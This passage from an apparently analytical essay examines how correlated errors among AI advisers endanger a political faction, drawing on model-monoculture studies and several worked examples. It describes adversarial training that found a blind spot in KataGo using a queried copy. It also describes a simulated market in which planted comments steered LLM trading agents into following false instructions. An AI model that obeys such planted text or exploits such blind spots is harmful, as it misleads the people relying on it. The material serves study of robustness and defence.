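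Chen also tried to predict that 5.2% from the correlations between pairs of models. He used the Gaussian copula, a formula analysts had applied to pools of mortgages, and it predicted only 2.1%. Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose each of three models gets two of four questions wrong. If model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, all three miss question 1. If A misses 3 and 4, B misses 2 and 4, and C misses 2 and 3, they never all miss the same question. In both cases, the errors of any two models are uncorrelated.

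With only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models, so a few bad questions could account for much of the gap. Chen works alone at a company, and other researchers have not yet repeated the measurement.

His results on choosing between models are more directly useful to a faction. In a pool of 15 models, the best one was right on 92.3% of a mixed set of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Software that tried to predict which model to trust closed about 9% of that gap, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When a language model chose, it picked the best overall model every time. On a harder set the gap was wider, at 85% against 97%, so the pool often contained a right answer that the best model had missed. Similarly, a faction whose two advisers disagree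 about a coalition knows that one of them is right but still has to work out which.

Chen found that errors were somewhat less correlated between models from different developers. On the mixed set, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. By the effective-number formula, two models from the same developer are worth 1.31 independent models, and two from different developers are worth 1.37. Spiro's three forecasters also came from three different companies, and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. A mix of different models did beat repeated answers from one model when their quality was similar, but adding a much weaker model for variety can easily do more harm than good.

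### How much of the agreement is difficulty

These figures would be less worrying if models mostly fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together on 4%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and on each of the others, each model independently has a 60% chance of being right. They would then be wrong together on 8%.

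In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested this explanation on data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses these to calculate how often each model should be right. For multiple-choice questions, they gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a tempting wrong answer also counted as hard. They then measured the remaining correlation and treated it as evidence of monoculture.

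The models looked strongly correlated in an analysis that assumed all questions were equally difficult, as they had in the earlier studies. When the analysis let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this reading, the correlations that Kim and colleagues found mostly reflected the difficulty of the exam questions.

But Jo and colleagues then showed that the adjustment can hide real similarity. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 40 of them using the same method, random forests. When they analysed only the random forests, these did not appear correlated, even though they work in much the same way. The correlation emerged once the researchers added models of other kinds. Similarly, on HELM, OpenAI's models looked independent of each other until the researchers added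 models from other developers.

A method that estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers can miss errors the models share. If forty similar models all fail on a question, and no other model gets it right, the method rates the question as hard. By this test, a group of advisers who all misunderstand provincial voters would seem to be independent advisers facing difficult provincial questions. A monoculture therefore becomes harder to detect in the data as it gets worse.

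A more elaborate statistical model can't settle the matter either. Jo and colleagues prove that some set of hidden factors can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers while treating the models as independent. An analyst will therefore never find monoculture if the analysis allows enough hidden factors, but will find it everywhere if it allows too few. The analyst has to decide beforehand which kinds of similarity don't count as monoculture.

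It is unclear whether the HELM models are independent. A single scale of ability describes them well, which would be true if they were independent, but also if they were too alike for their differences to show. The Hugging Face data point more clearly to some monoculture. Those models fall into two clusters that follow developer and model family, not accuracy or subject strengths. Adding a factor for these clusters would make the correlation disappear, but it wouldn't rule out monoculture, since shared origin is what most people mean by the term.

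Models may all fail on the same questions because they share a blind spot or because the questions are hard for everyone. To find out which, researchers could give the questions to informed people, or compare the models with one whose training data did not overlap with theirs. If informed people find the questions easy, the models share a blind spot, but if people fail as well, the questions are probably hard for everyone.

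Models that fail together can't correct each other, whatever the cause, so a faction that only wants to know whether a vote among models will help can ignore the dispute over why they fail. The cause matters when the faction decides what to do next. If the models share a defect, it should look for an adviser who learned about politics in some other way. If the question itself is hard, it should stake less on the answer.

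### Giving a model different evidence

Two models that read the same misleading report may both repeat its errors. Suppose a polling firm's figures are typically off by 3 points in either direction, and a rival firm's errors are equally large but independent. Averaging the two firms' figures reduces the typical error to about 2.1 points. Having two models read the same firm's polls leaves the typical error at 3 points.

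Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied models that share information in a simulated financial market. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared what was left. This leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010.

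That floor implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so combining any number of such models would be worth at most about two independent ones. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, and sharing a developer did not predict it. The 21 pairs all came from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than 21 separate pairs would be. The leftover behaviour can also include sensible responses to an analyst's opinion, so it is not the same as error.

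Ross and colleagues then placed models in a market for one stock, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. As models replaced more of these random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When the models' shared information was sound, their agreement helped because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

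In another version, every model received eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding more models made the price less accurate because they all received the same comments.

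The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions. The experiment included no human traders, who might also have believed the comments. Each market contained only one family of models, so the results do not show whether a mix of models from different developers would have resisted the comments better.

Still, the experiment suggests that a faction would learn more from a second opinion if it gave one model national polls and the other reports from local organisers, then compared their recommendations. If both models get the same briefing, their agreement mostly confirms that the briefing favours one conclusion. Different evidence isn't always better, though, because a model with poor information will be less accurate.

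### Asking a person

Berger and colleagues tested a way to combine people with AI. A person and a model each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 55% of the time, the model is right 57% of the time, and all errors are independent. The procedure is then right 58.5% of the time, compared with 57% for the model alone and 57.5% for a majority vote of three people. But if people are no better than a coin toss and the model is right 55% of the time, the procedure is right only 52.5% of the time, so following the model alone would be better.

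In tests on existing data from six tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis, the detection of faked videos and geopolitical forecasting, the procedure beat a vote of three people every time, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the model alone was more accurate than the combination on all six tasks.

On five of the six tasks, people's decisions resembled each other's more than they resembled the model's. So a person who wants a different view is usually more likely to get one from a model than from another person. The difference was too small to make up for the people's lower accuracy. Only one of the six tasks used a language model, and on most tasks the people had no private knowledge of the case.

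A faction's members may be better placed than a second model to give a second opinion. Berger and colleagues cite research suggesting that people and AI complement each other best when people have knowledge from experience that the AI cannot access, and both kinds of information matter. A local organiser who knows that a regional boss never forgives an insult has this kind of knowledge. But the organiser's opinion would probably add little to a national budget forecast, where the organiser and the model both draw on newspaper reports.

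The person should answer before seeing the model's advice, as Sibony advised for meetings. Berger and colleagues note that people advised by AI often accept its bad recommendations and reject its good ones.

Disagreement between advisers can also warn that a central assumption has failed, but only if the second adviser is accurate enough. The first adviser is right 58% of the time while its assumption about voters holds and 28% of the time when it fails. A second adviser who doesn't rely on that assumption, and is right 55% of the time in either case, would disagree with the first on 49% of decisions when the assumption holds and 52% when it fails. The faction would need about 2,400 decisions to distinguish these rates reliably. If the second adviser were right 80% of the time, the rates would be 45% and 63%, and about 64 decisions would be enough. But the faction should then simply follow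 the second adviser, so the warning is most useful when the faction can consult the better judge only occasionally, as with a retired party leader.

### When everyone consults the same model

Rival groups can also consult the same model. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared model is better than each group's own judgment. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. A human evaluator ranks the good applicant first half the time and second the other half. An algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 10% and last 20%.

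If each firm uses its own independent evaluator, one of the firms hires the good applicant 87.5% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the figure falls to 80%, because neither firm hires the good applicant when the algorithm ranks that person last. But each firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 43.75% if both had used independent evaluators.

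The result depends on the numbers used, and an algorithm that almost always ranked the good applicant first or second would be better for both firms. Applicants may also gain from a shared model. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that firms hire about as many people with or without one, and that applicants who receive offers have more firms to choose from when the model is shared.

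Kim and colleagues had language models rank real CVs to study the effect on rejected applicants. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of this increase is appropriate, since careful recruiters would also reject the same unsuitable people.

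The University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published a report on 23 November 2026 on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) summarises the report's main distinction, between concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one supplier, so one breakdown affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, designs or assumptions, even when no supplier has broken down.

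Correlation is harder to notice because the only sign of it may be a pattern of similar claims, complaints and lawsuits against unrelated companies, rather than a single event. According to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, Zurich's report warns that using several AI suppliers can give companies a false sense of security. The evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. These are a good guide to what an insurer fears, but the researchers did not measure how often different systems fail together.

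Developers can sometimes make models that fail on different cases, depending on what causes the errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold distinguish errors due to chance in training from errors due to gaps in the data. Several models trained on the same data will often fail on different cases if the errors are due to chance, but they may all fail on the same cases if the data lack the relevant examples.

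Suppose one political contest in a thousand involves a boss who never forgives an insult. A training set of 1,000 contests has a 37% chance of including no such boss, and training ten models on the same set would not supply the missing evidence. The developer would need about 4,600 contests to bring that chance below 1%. For a faction, the missing evidence may exist only in its members' memories.

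Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. With the market as concentrated as that for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of use, the clients' agents were equivalent to about two independent decision-makers, however many clients there were. Spreading clients evenly over many providers raised this number only to 3.5. The calculation takes the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, and assumes that personal circumstances account for 40% of the variation in the agents' views.

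In the simulation, diversifying providers barely reduced the worst market-wide sell-offs. Different opinions about shares mostly moved money from one share to another. The sell-offs came from automatic rules that made many agents sell at the same time, for example whenever prices became more volatile. Combining varied rules between clients, trades spread over several days and limits on how much agents could trade in a falling market cut the worst sell-offs by 63%. Diversifying providers did, however, limit the damage if someone compromised one of them.

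Kohli is an independent researcher, and the result depends on how he modelled the market, but it suggests that a faction should examine its rules for acting on advice as well as its choice of adviser. If its rule is to commit everything as soon as the adviser gives a 70% chance of success, a second model with similar views will trigger that rule at the same moment. If the faction committed in stages, it could learn from an early failure that the advice was wrong while it could still change course.

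## When opponents can choose the situation

A weather forecaster's past accuracy is a fair guide to next year's because the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. The faction's opponents do respond to what it does, and they help decide which bills come to a vote, when a scandal breaks and who challenges whom. The adviser's 55% depends on the mix of situations, which an event such as a border dispute could change and a rival can change deliberately.

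Suppose the adviser is always wrong in a blind spot that covers 2% of ordinary situations, and right 56% of the time elsewhere. Its average accuracy is 0.98 × 56%, or about 55%. If a rival raises the blind spot's share to 30%, the average falls to 0.70 × 56%, or about 39%. Over 100 decisions, if errors are otherwise independent, the faction's chance of getting more right than wrong drops from about 81% to about 1%.

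The rival needs to choose only about 29 of the 100 situations to achieve this and can leave the rest to chance. Choosing nine is enough to lower the adviser's accuracy to 50% and eliminate its advantage.

If an adviser's errors are independent, a rival can't choose situations where the adviser will err, because nobody can predict which recommendations will be wrong. But anyone who knows the adviser's blind spot can predict the errors in it, even without being a good judge of politics in general.

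A rival would be slow to find the blind spot from the faction's public record, because the adviser is also wrong on 44% of other decisions. Seeing the faction choose badly once in some kind of situation raises the probability that this kind is a blind spot only from 2% to about 4%. The probability passes 50% only after five bad choices in a row in the same kind of situation. A rival with a private copy of the adviser could see its recommendations in thousands of imagined situations without waiting for any to occur.

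### The attack on KataGo

Researchers have used a copy in this way against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and it normally searches possible continuations before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network about any position, but could not see the network's internal values. The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points, and worked only when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with an extra rule and trained the attacker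 again. The attacker then learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and to surround and capture the ring.

When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

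The attacker is a poor Go player and lost to Tony Wang, a novice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points in games listed under *Human games* on the project's website. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. In the games KataGo lost this way, it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late on, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. A person relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

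Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help. Wang and colleagues report that he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

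The weakness extends to other Go programs. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but it loses to novices, so one would expect it to win none. People adapted the method better than the program did. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with it, and others have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, whose code is not public.

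### Attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate, with 65,536 positions examined per move |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of ring positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
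| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network | 78% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker, it found larger, differently shaped rings that KataGo still misjudged. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

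In the second defence, the final defender could beat every earlier attacker but still often lost to the last one. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. So the defence made the program harder to beat, provided it had time to search.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo was judging large groups by a local rule that fails on rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was weaker than KataGo but still played at the level of top humans, and it was also vulnerable to rings. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays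 only itself may seldom meet strategies it would not choose.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, 2025), the conference version of the study, again reports that no defence withstood an attacker trained against it. According to KataGo's updates, the first official release with transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began moving to them in late August. The developers call these networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The updates do not mention ring attacks, and nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained attacker. The 2024 result suggests that switching to transformers will not by itself remove the vulnerability, although Tseng and colleagues left open that a much deeper transformer might.

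KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a 2026 match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly equal. Yet Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### From Go to politics

KataGo lost at Go even though both players can see the whole board. It was also a specialist, trained on more games than any person could play, in a game where every opponent is trying to win. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these features should favour the defender, and because players have only a limited set of legal moves. A political adviser has to deal with hidden facts and can be surprised in far more ways. Since superhuman play did not rule out a weakness of this kind, there is little reason to assume that a 55%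 hit rate does.

An attacker has a much harder job in politics than in Go. The program that beat KataGo played a great many practice games against a fixed opponent, and the rules of Go settled who had won each one. A rival with a copy of the faction's adviser can find out what it will recommend, but not whether the recommendation would fail in real life. For that, the rival needs political knowledge the adviser lacks, such as which regional boss never forgives an insult.

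A political rival also controls less than a Go player, who makes half the moves in a game, because many of the questions a faction faces come from recessions, court rulings and illnesses. The 30% in the example is an assumption, and no study has measured how far a political rival could raise that share. But some situations are easy to create. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was cautious until it faced a deadline, and an opponent can often impose a deadline by making an offer that expires.

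Finally, the faction can learn during the contest, while the copy of KataGo could not. A faction that loses two votes in the same way may stop following the advice. The Go experiments are therefore good evidence that weak players can exploit a weakness in a very accurate system, but poor evidence of how often political rivals would find one.

### False evidence in 1944

A rival who can't find a blind spot in an adviser may be able to create one by corrupting the adviser's evidence. The false comments did this to trading agents in Ross and colleagues' simulated market, and the Allies did it to German intelligence before the Normandy landings in 1944.

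The German army department Fremde Heere West (Foreign Armies West) estimated how many Allied divisions were in Britain. It relied partly on agents there, but the British had caught them or were running them as double agents. The most productive was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* reports that he sent 500 radio messages from London to Madrid between 1 January and 6 June 1944, and that his reports went on to the German high command and Fremde Heere West. He credited much of the information to sub-agents he had invented, including a former sailor in Swansea who supposedly had his own informants in Exeter and Harwich, so reports that seemed to come from witnesses all over the country had one source.

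Warfare History Network gives the German estimate as 89 divisions, when the Allies had about 50 in Britain. According to the same account, Colonel Alexis von Roenne, who headed Fremde Heere West, inflated the total, and the SD, the Nazi Party's intelligence service, passed it to Hitler without halving it. If so, the deception explains only part of the excess. Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* (2019) reports that the last German assessment before the landings, dated 31 May, also included six divisions at unidentified locations, presumably in southern England.

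The inflated count helped the Allies convince the Germans that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, led by an army group that existed largely on paper. If dozens of divisions were still waiting in Britain after 6 June, the Normandy landings could be a diversion, and on 9 June Pujol reported that they were. *Double Cross 1944* (2024), a review of a book about the double agents, says the deception led Hitler to hold army reserves in place for more than a month. The Germans repeatedly had to decide whether to move those reserves, and the same false count affected each decision.

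The British could also read many German coded messages, so they could see which stories the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. The attacking program had roughly the same advantage because it could query KataGo.

The deception's effect is uncertain, because the Pas de Calais offered the shortest crossing and many German commanders already expected the invasion there. Some reserves would probably have stayed there anyway. The episode is better evidence of how a single channel can fail. Another hundred messages from Pujol would have made the German analysts more confident but no more accurate, while one good aerial survey of the supposed army camps might have exposed the deception. A faction whose adviser relies on one polling firm to gauge public opinion is similarly vulnerable if a rival can influence that firm.

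### Keeping the adviser secret

Keeping secret which model is in use gives partial protection. It denies rivals a copy to practise on, which was essential for training the program that beat KataGo. It protects less against methods developed elsewhere. Pelrine beat a KataGo program on a public server without access to its network, and players have beaten programs whose code they had never seen. Language models often share wrong answers, so a rival could look for weaknesses in a public model and try them on the secret one. This might work less well than in Go, where the leading programs all learned in much the same way.

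Secrecy also has drawbacks. The faction can't invite outsiders to look for faults, so it has to do all the testing itself. Outsiders found KataGo's flaw, and Wang and colleagues gave Wu records of their games that he could use in training. Openness alone had not been enough. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited the flaw until people set out to break the program. The faction also risks relying on protection it no longer has if its secret leaks unnoticed.

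The faction could instead change advisers often. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained against an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones. But the ring weakness persisted through years of updates, and each new adviser starts without a track record.

### Deciding at random

The faction could also make itself unpredictable. If a footballer always aims penalties to the left, goalkeepers will soon start diving that way, and choosing sides at random solves the problem. Randomness has little downside when the options are about equally good and the main danger is that an opponent will guess the choice, as with the date of a surprise vote.

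The faction could decide some of its questions by tossing a coin and follow the adviser on the rest. Tossing a coin does more harm when one option is better and the adviser has some ability to identify it.

| Decisions made by coin toss | Accuracy with a 2% blind spot | Accuracy when a rival raises it to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 39% |
| Half | 52% | 45% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Each coin toss reduces the damage a rival can do but gives up some of the adviser's advantage. Steering stops benefiting the rival only if the faction tosses a coin for every decision, which makes the adviser useless. The ordinary variation in a language model's answers can't replace the coin, because in a blind spot the model may give nearly the same answer every time.

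Choosing at random among several good advisers takes fewer resources. Suppose the faction picks one of three equally accurate advisers at random for each decision, and each adviser has a different blind spot. The faction is still right about 55% of the time in ordinary conditions. If a rival raises one adviser's blind spot to 30% of situations, accuracy falls only to about 50%, because two times out of three the faction consults an adviser without that blind spot. Finding three equally good advisers whose blind spots don't overlap is difficult. The faction must also explain its choices to allies, who may object to a leadership vote that depended on a lottery.

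Tseng and colleagues suggest another defence, in which the defender keeps updating while an attacker is learning to beat it. A faction can do a simple version by recording which kinds of situation its failures come from. Suppose it already suspects a rival of steering and thinks there is a 30% chance that a recurring situation is a blind spot. Two failures in a row would raise that chance to about 69%. The faction could then stop following the adviser on such questions, though about three times in ten the advice would be sound and the failures just bad luck.

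## Whether a faction with one AI adviser should expect a blind spot

The faction may run into its adviser's weak points in ordinary politics, even if no rival steers it towards them. The argument for expecting this has four premises.

1. On average, the adviser gives the faction an edge on each decision.
2. The faction follows the adviser on many decisions.
3. A material share of the adviser's errors has a common cause.
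4. The faction does not notice and correct those errors in time.

If all four are true, the faction's chance of overall success approaches the chance that the adviser is right on the shared matters, no matter how many decisions it makes. For example, when a single assumption about voters had a 90% chance of holding, the faction's chance of success over 1,000 decisions was also about 90%.

The common cause must also do enough damage. If a false judgement spoils only a few decisions, the adviser's edge on the rest will outweigh them. Suppose that a share s of the faction's decisions relies on one judgement. When the judgement is false, the adviser is right with probability b on those decisions and with probability c on all the others. Its overall accuracy falls below 50% when

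s > (c − 0.5)/(c − b)

| Accuracy on other decisions (c) | Accuracy on affected decisions (b) | Share of decisions that must rely on the false judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 28% | 19% |
| 55% | 40% | 33% |
| 65% | 28% | 41% |
| 65% | 40% | 60% |

A small edge is therefore easy to lose. If a single false judgement underlies a fifth of a faction's decisions, the faction can fall behind in the long run with an adviser that is right 55% of the time, but stay ahead with one that is right 65% of the time.

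### The edge and the habit of following it

The best AI forecasters now come close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers, but they seem weaker at predicting what a choice would lead to. An edge of a few points is therefore plausible on routine decisions but less certain on rare, large ones, which have few precedents. The argument needs only an edge on average, so this premise is probably the easiest to accept.

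People also seem willing to follow an AI adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the human 65%.

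Following the adviser less often gives little protection. Suppose the faction follows it on 80% of decisions and for the rest relies on its own judgement, which is no better than a coin toss. If the adviser's assumption fails and its accuracy falls to 28%, the faction is still right only about 32% of the time.

### How many judgements the decisions share

A budget and a leadership vote draw partly on unrelated knowledge, such as tax revenue figures for the budget and the party's rules for the vote. An adviser could be hopeless at one and excellent at the other, and such errors would tend to average out across a varied set of decisions.

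But both decisions also depend on how the public will react and who will defect. A tax rise is a good idea only if voters tolerate it and the coalition partner stays. An early leadership vote is a good idea only if the leader stays popular and her allies keep their promises. The same two judgements affect which bills to back, which regional boss to court and how to respond to a scandal.

Dividing the faction's decisions among a few judgements can be worse than relying on one. Suppose the decisions are split into equal groups, and each group relies on its own judgement, which has an independent 90% chance of being right. The adviser is right 58% of the time in groups where the judgement is right and 28% of the time where it is wrong.

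| Separate judgements | False judgements that bring overall accuracy below 50% | Chance of this happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |
| 20 | 6 | 1% |

With three judgements, the faction has three chances to make a mistake, and one mistake lowers its overall accuracy to 48%. It fails more often than it would if everything depended on one judgement, but less severely. Over only 100 decisions, it comes out ahead about 76% of the time with three judgements and 84% with one. Variety gives strong protection only when the decisions rest on many separate judgements.

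A question such as "who will defect?" may also count as many judgements, because the adviser can be wrong about one member of parliament and right about the next. The danger comes from anything the separate answers share, such as an assumption that members obey whoever controls their careers. If the adviser has learned about each member separately, from many kinds of evidence, the table's last row describes the faction better than the second row does.

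The sources that AI systems can read may be another common cause. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment on political advice in Japan. It argues that news organisations which scrutinise political claims increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites remain fully open. The models then treat campaign material as neutral data and, to avoid appearing biased, repeat claims instead of evaluating them. An adviser with this weakness might overrate the parties that publish most, in questions about elections or coalitions. A faction that also gave its adviser reports from its own organisers would depend less on what is online.

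### Whether the adviser knows where it is ignorant

A strong model may give a probability near 50% when it has little information about a subject, or flag that many of its recommendations depend on one assumption. If it does so reliably, errors shared across its recommendations do much less harm.

Suppose half of the faction's decisions rely on a false judgement, so that the adviser is right 28% of the time on those and 58% of the time on the others, or 43% overall. The adviser flags some of the affected decisions as doubtful, and the faction tosses a coin for them. The adviser would have to flag about 64% of the affected decisions for the faction to get half of all its decisions right. If the faction could instead ask a local organiser who is right 70% of the time, the adviser would have to flag only a third, so warnings help more when the faction has someone else to ask.

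An AI adviser is least likely to give a warning in a blind spot. KataGo, for example, gave almost none before it lost its ring of stones. A model may report low confidence about a small province because it lacks data there, yet make confident errors about provincial voters in general. Asking the adviser how sure it is can therefore reduce errors from missing information, but it helps much less when the adviser has learned something false.

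### Whether the faction notices in time

Suppose the central assumption about voters is false, and the faction can restore the adviser's accuracy to 58% once it discovers this. Over 100 decisions, the faction will get about half right if it corrects the adviser by the 27th. If it does so later, its early losses will on average outweigh its later gains.

When the faction knew both possible hit rates and the outcome of every decision, it needed about 24 decisions to become 90% confident that the assumption had failed. That would be just in time, but political feedback is rarely so good. If only one decision in four has a clear outcome, the faction needs about 96 decisions. If every decision seems to have a clear outcome but the faction misjudges a quarter of the outcomes, it needs about 97. In both cases, the series is almost over by the time the faction reaches that confidence.

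A faction's mistakes about the public tend to last longer than its mistakes about colleagues, because they are harder to detect. A parliamentary vote shows within hours who defected, so a faction that compared each vote with its adviser's forecast could soon find an error about party loyalty. It is much harder to establish whether a tax rise made the government lose its majority three years later, because nobody sees the election that would have followed without the tax rise.

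Jones and colleagues tested how feedback affects trust in advisers that argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. In an experiment without feedback, participants accepted the always-wrong adviser's advice 48% of the time and the always-right adviser's 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, so people probably did not prefer bad advice, but they failed to tell it from good advice.

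The participants in the experiment with feedback were university students who had no stake in the outcome. The questions were also hard, and a separate group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Members of a faction know far more about their own party and have a strong reason to check. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes learned without feedback that a human adviser was poor, for instance when the adviser's estimates were much worse than their own. Their own study also found that true claims persuaded people more than false ones only when people were already very confident of their answer. A faction should therefore catch its adviser's mistakes about people its members know well, but is more likely to miss mistakes about voters they have never met.

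Feedback also limits the argument, because the number of decisions needed to discover a false assumption does not grow with the length of the series. A faction that misjudges a quarter of its results still needs only about 97 decisions to discover the error, and in a series of 1,000 it has until about the 267th to correct it. If feedback is steady and the faction uses it, its chance of success can therefore exceed the chance that the assumption was right. The original conclusion holds best for a faction that makes about a hundred decisions over several years, or whose decisive results come only at the end.

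### Israeli intelligence in October 1973

Human advisers can have the same problem. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack on two fronts. Prime Minister Golda Meir's government set up a commission of inquiry under the judge Shimon Agranat, which blamed what Israelis called "the conception".

The conception held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), military intelligence expected Egypt to wait for long-range aircraft and for Scud missiles that could deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974) found that the conception had in practice become obsolete. Because the prediction about Syria relied on the one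 about Egypt, a mistake about Egypt was also a mistake about Syria.

Israel's safeguard had the same weakness. The director of military intelligence had assured the army that he could warn it of an all-out attack in time to call up its reserves, and the army built its defence plans on that promise. The Agranat Commission found no basis for such an absolute assurance. The warning had to come from the branch that held the mistaken conception, so the error that made a warning necessary also made the branch less likely to give one. A faction that relies on its AI adviser to report when the adviser's own assumptions have failed has the same kind of safeguard.

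In the days before the war, the branch received numerous warning reports, whose value depended on whether they were independent. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 1% and then receives ten reports, each twice as likely to appear if war is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 91%. If the analyst attributes all ten to one harmless cause, such as a military exercise, they count as one report and the chance rises only to about 2%. People can therefore go wrong by treating independent evidence as correlated, as well as by treating correlated evidence as independent.

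At about 4.30 a.m. on Yom Kippur, fresh intelligence led the director to announce that war would begin on both fronts at 6 p.m., according to *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, an English version of the commission's partial report. The sirens sounded at 2 p.m., according to Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* (2017), so the army had about nine and a half hours instead of the thirteen and a half it expected.

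Historians and participants still dispute this account. Eli Zeira, the director, lost his post after the inquiry. In 1993 he blamed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and claimed that its best Egyptian source had been a double agent. According to the Wilson Quarterly, most intelligence officers reject this. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, describes a continuing debate about whether intelligence officials or politicians were to blame. He also questions the popular view that groupthink explains the surprise, and notes in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions.

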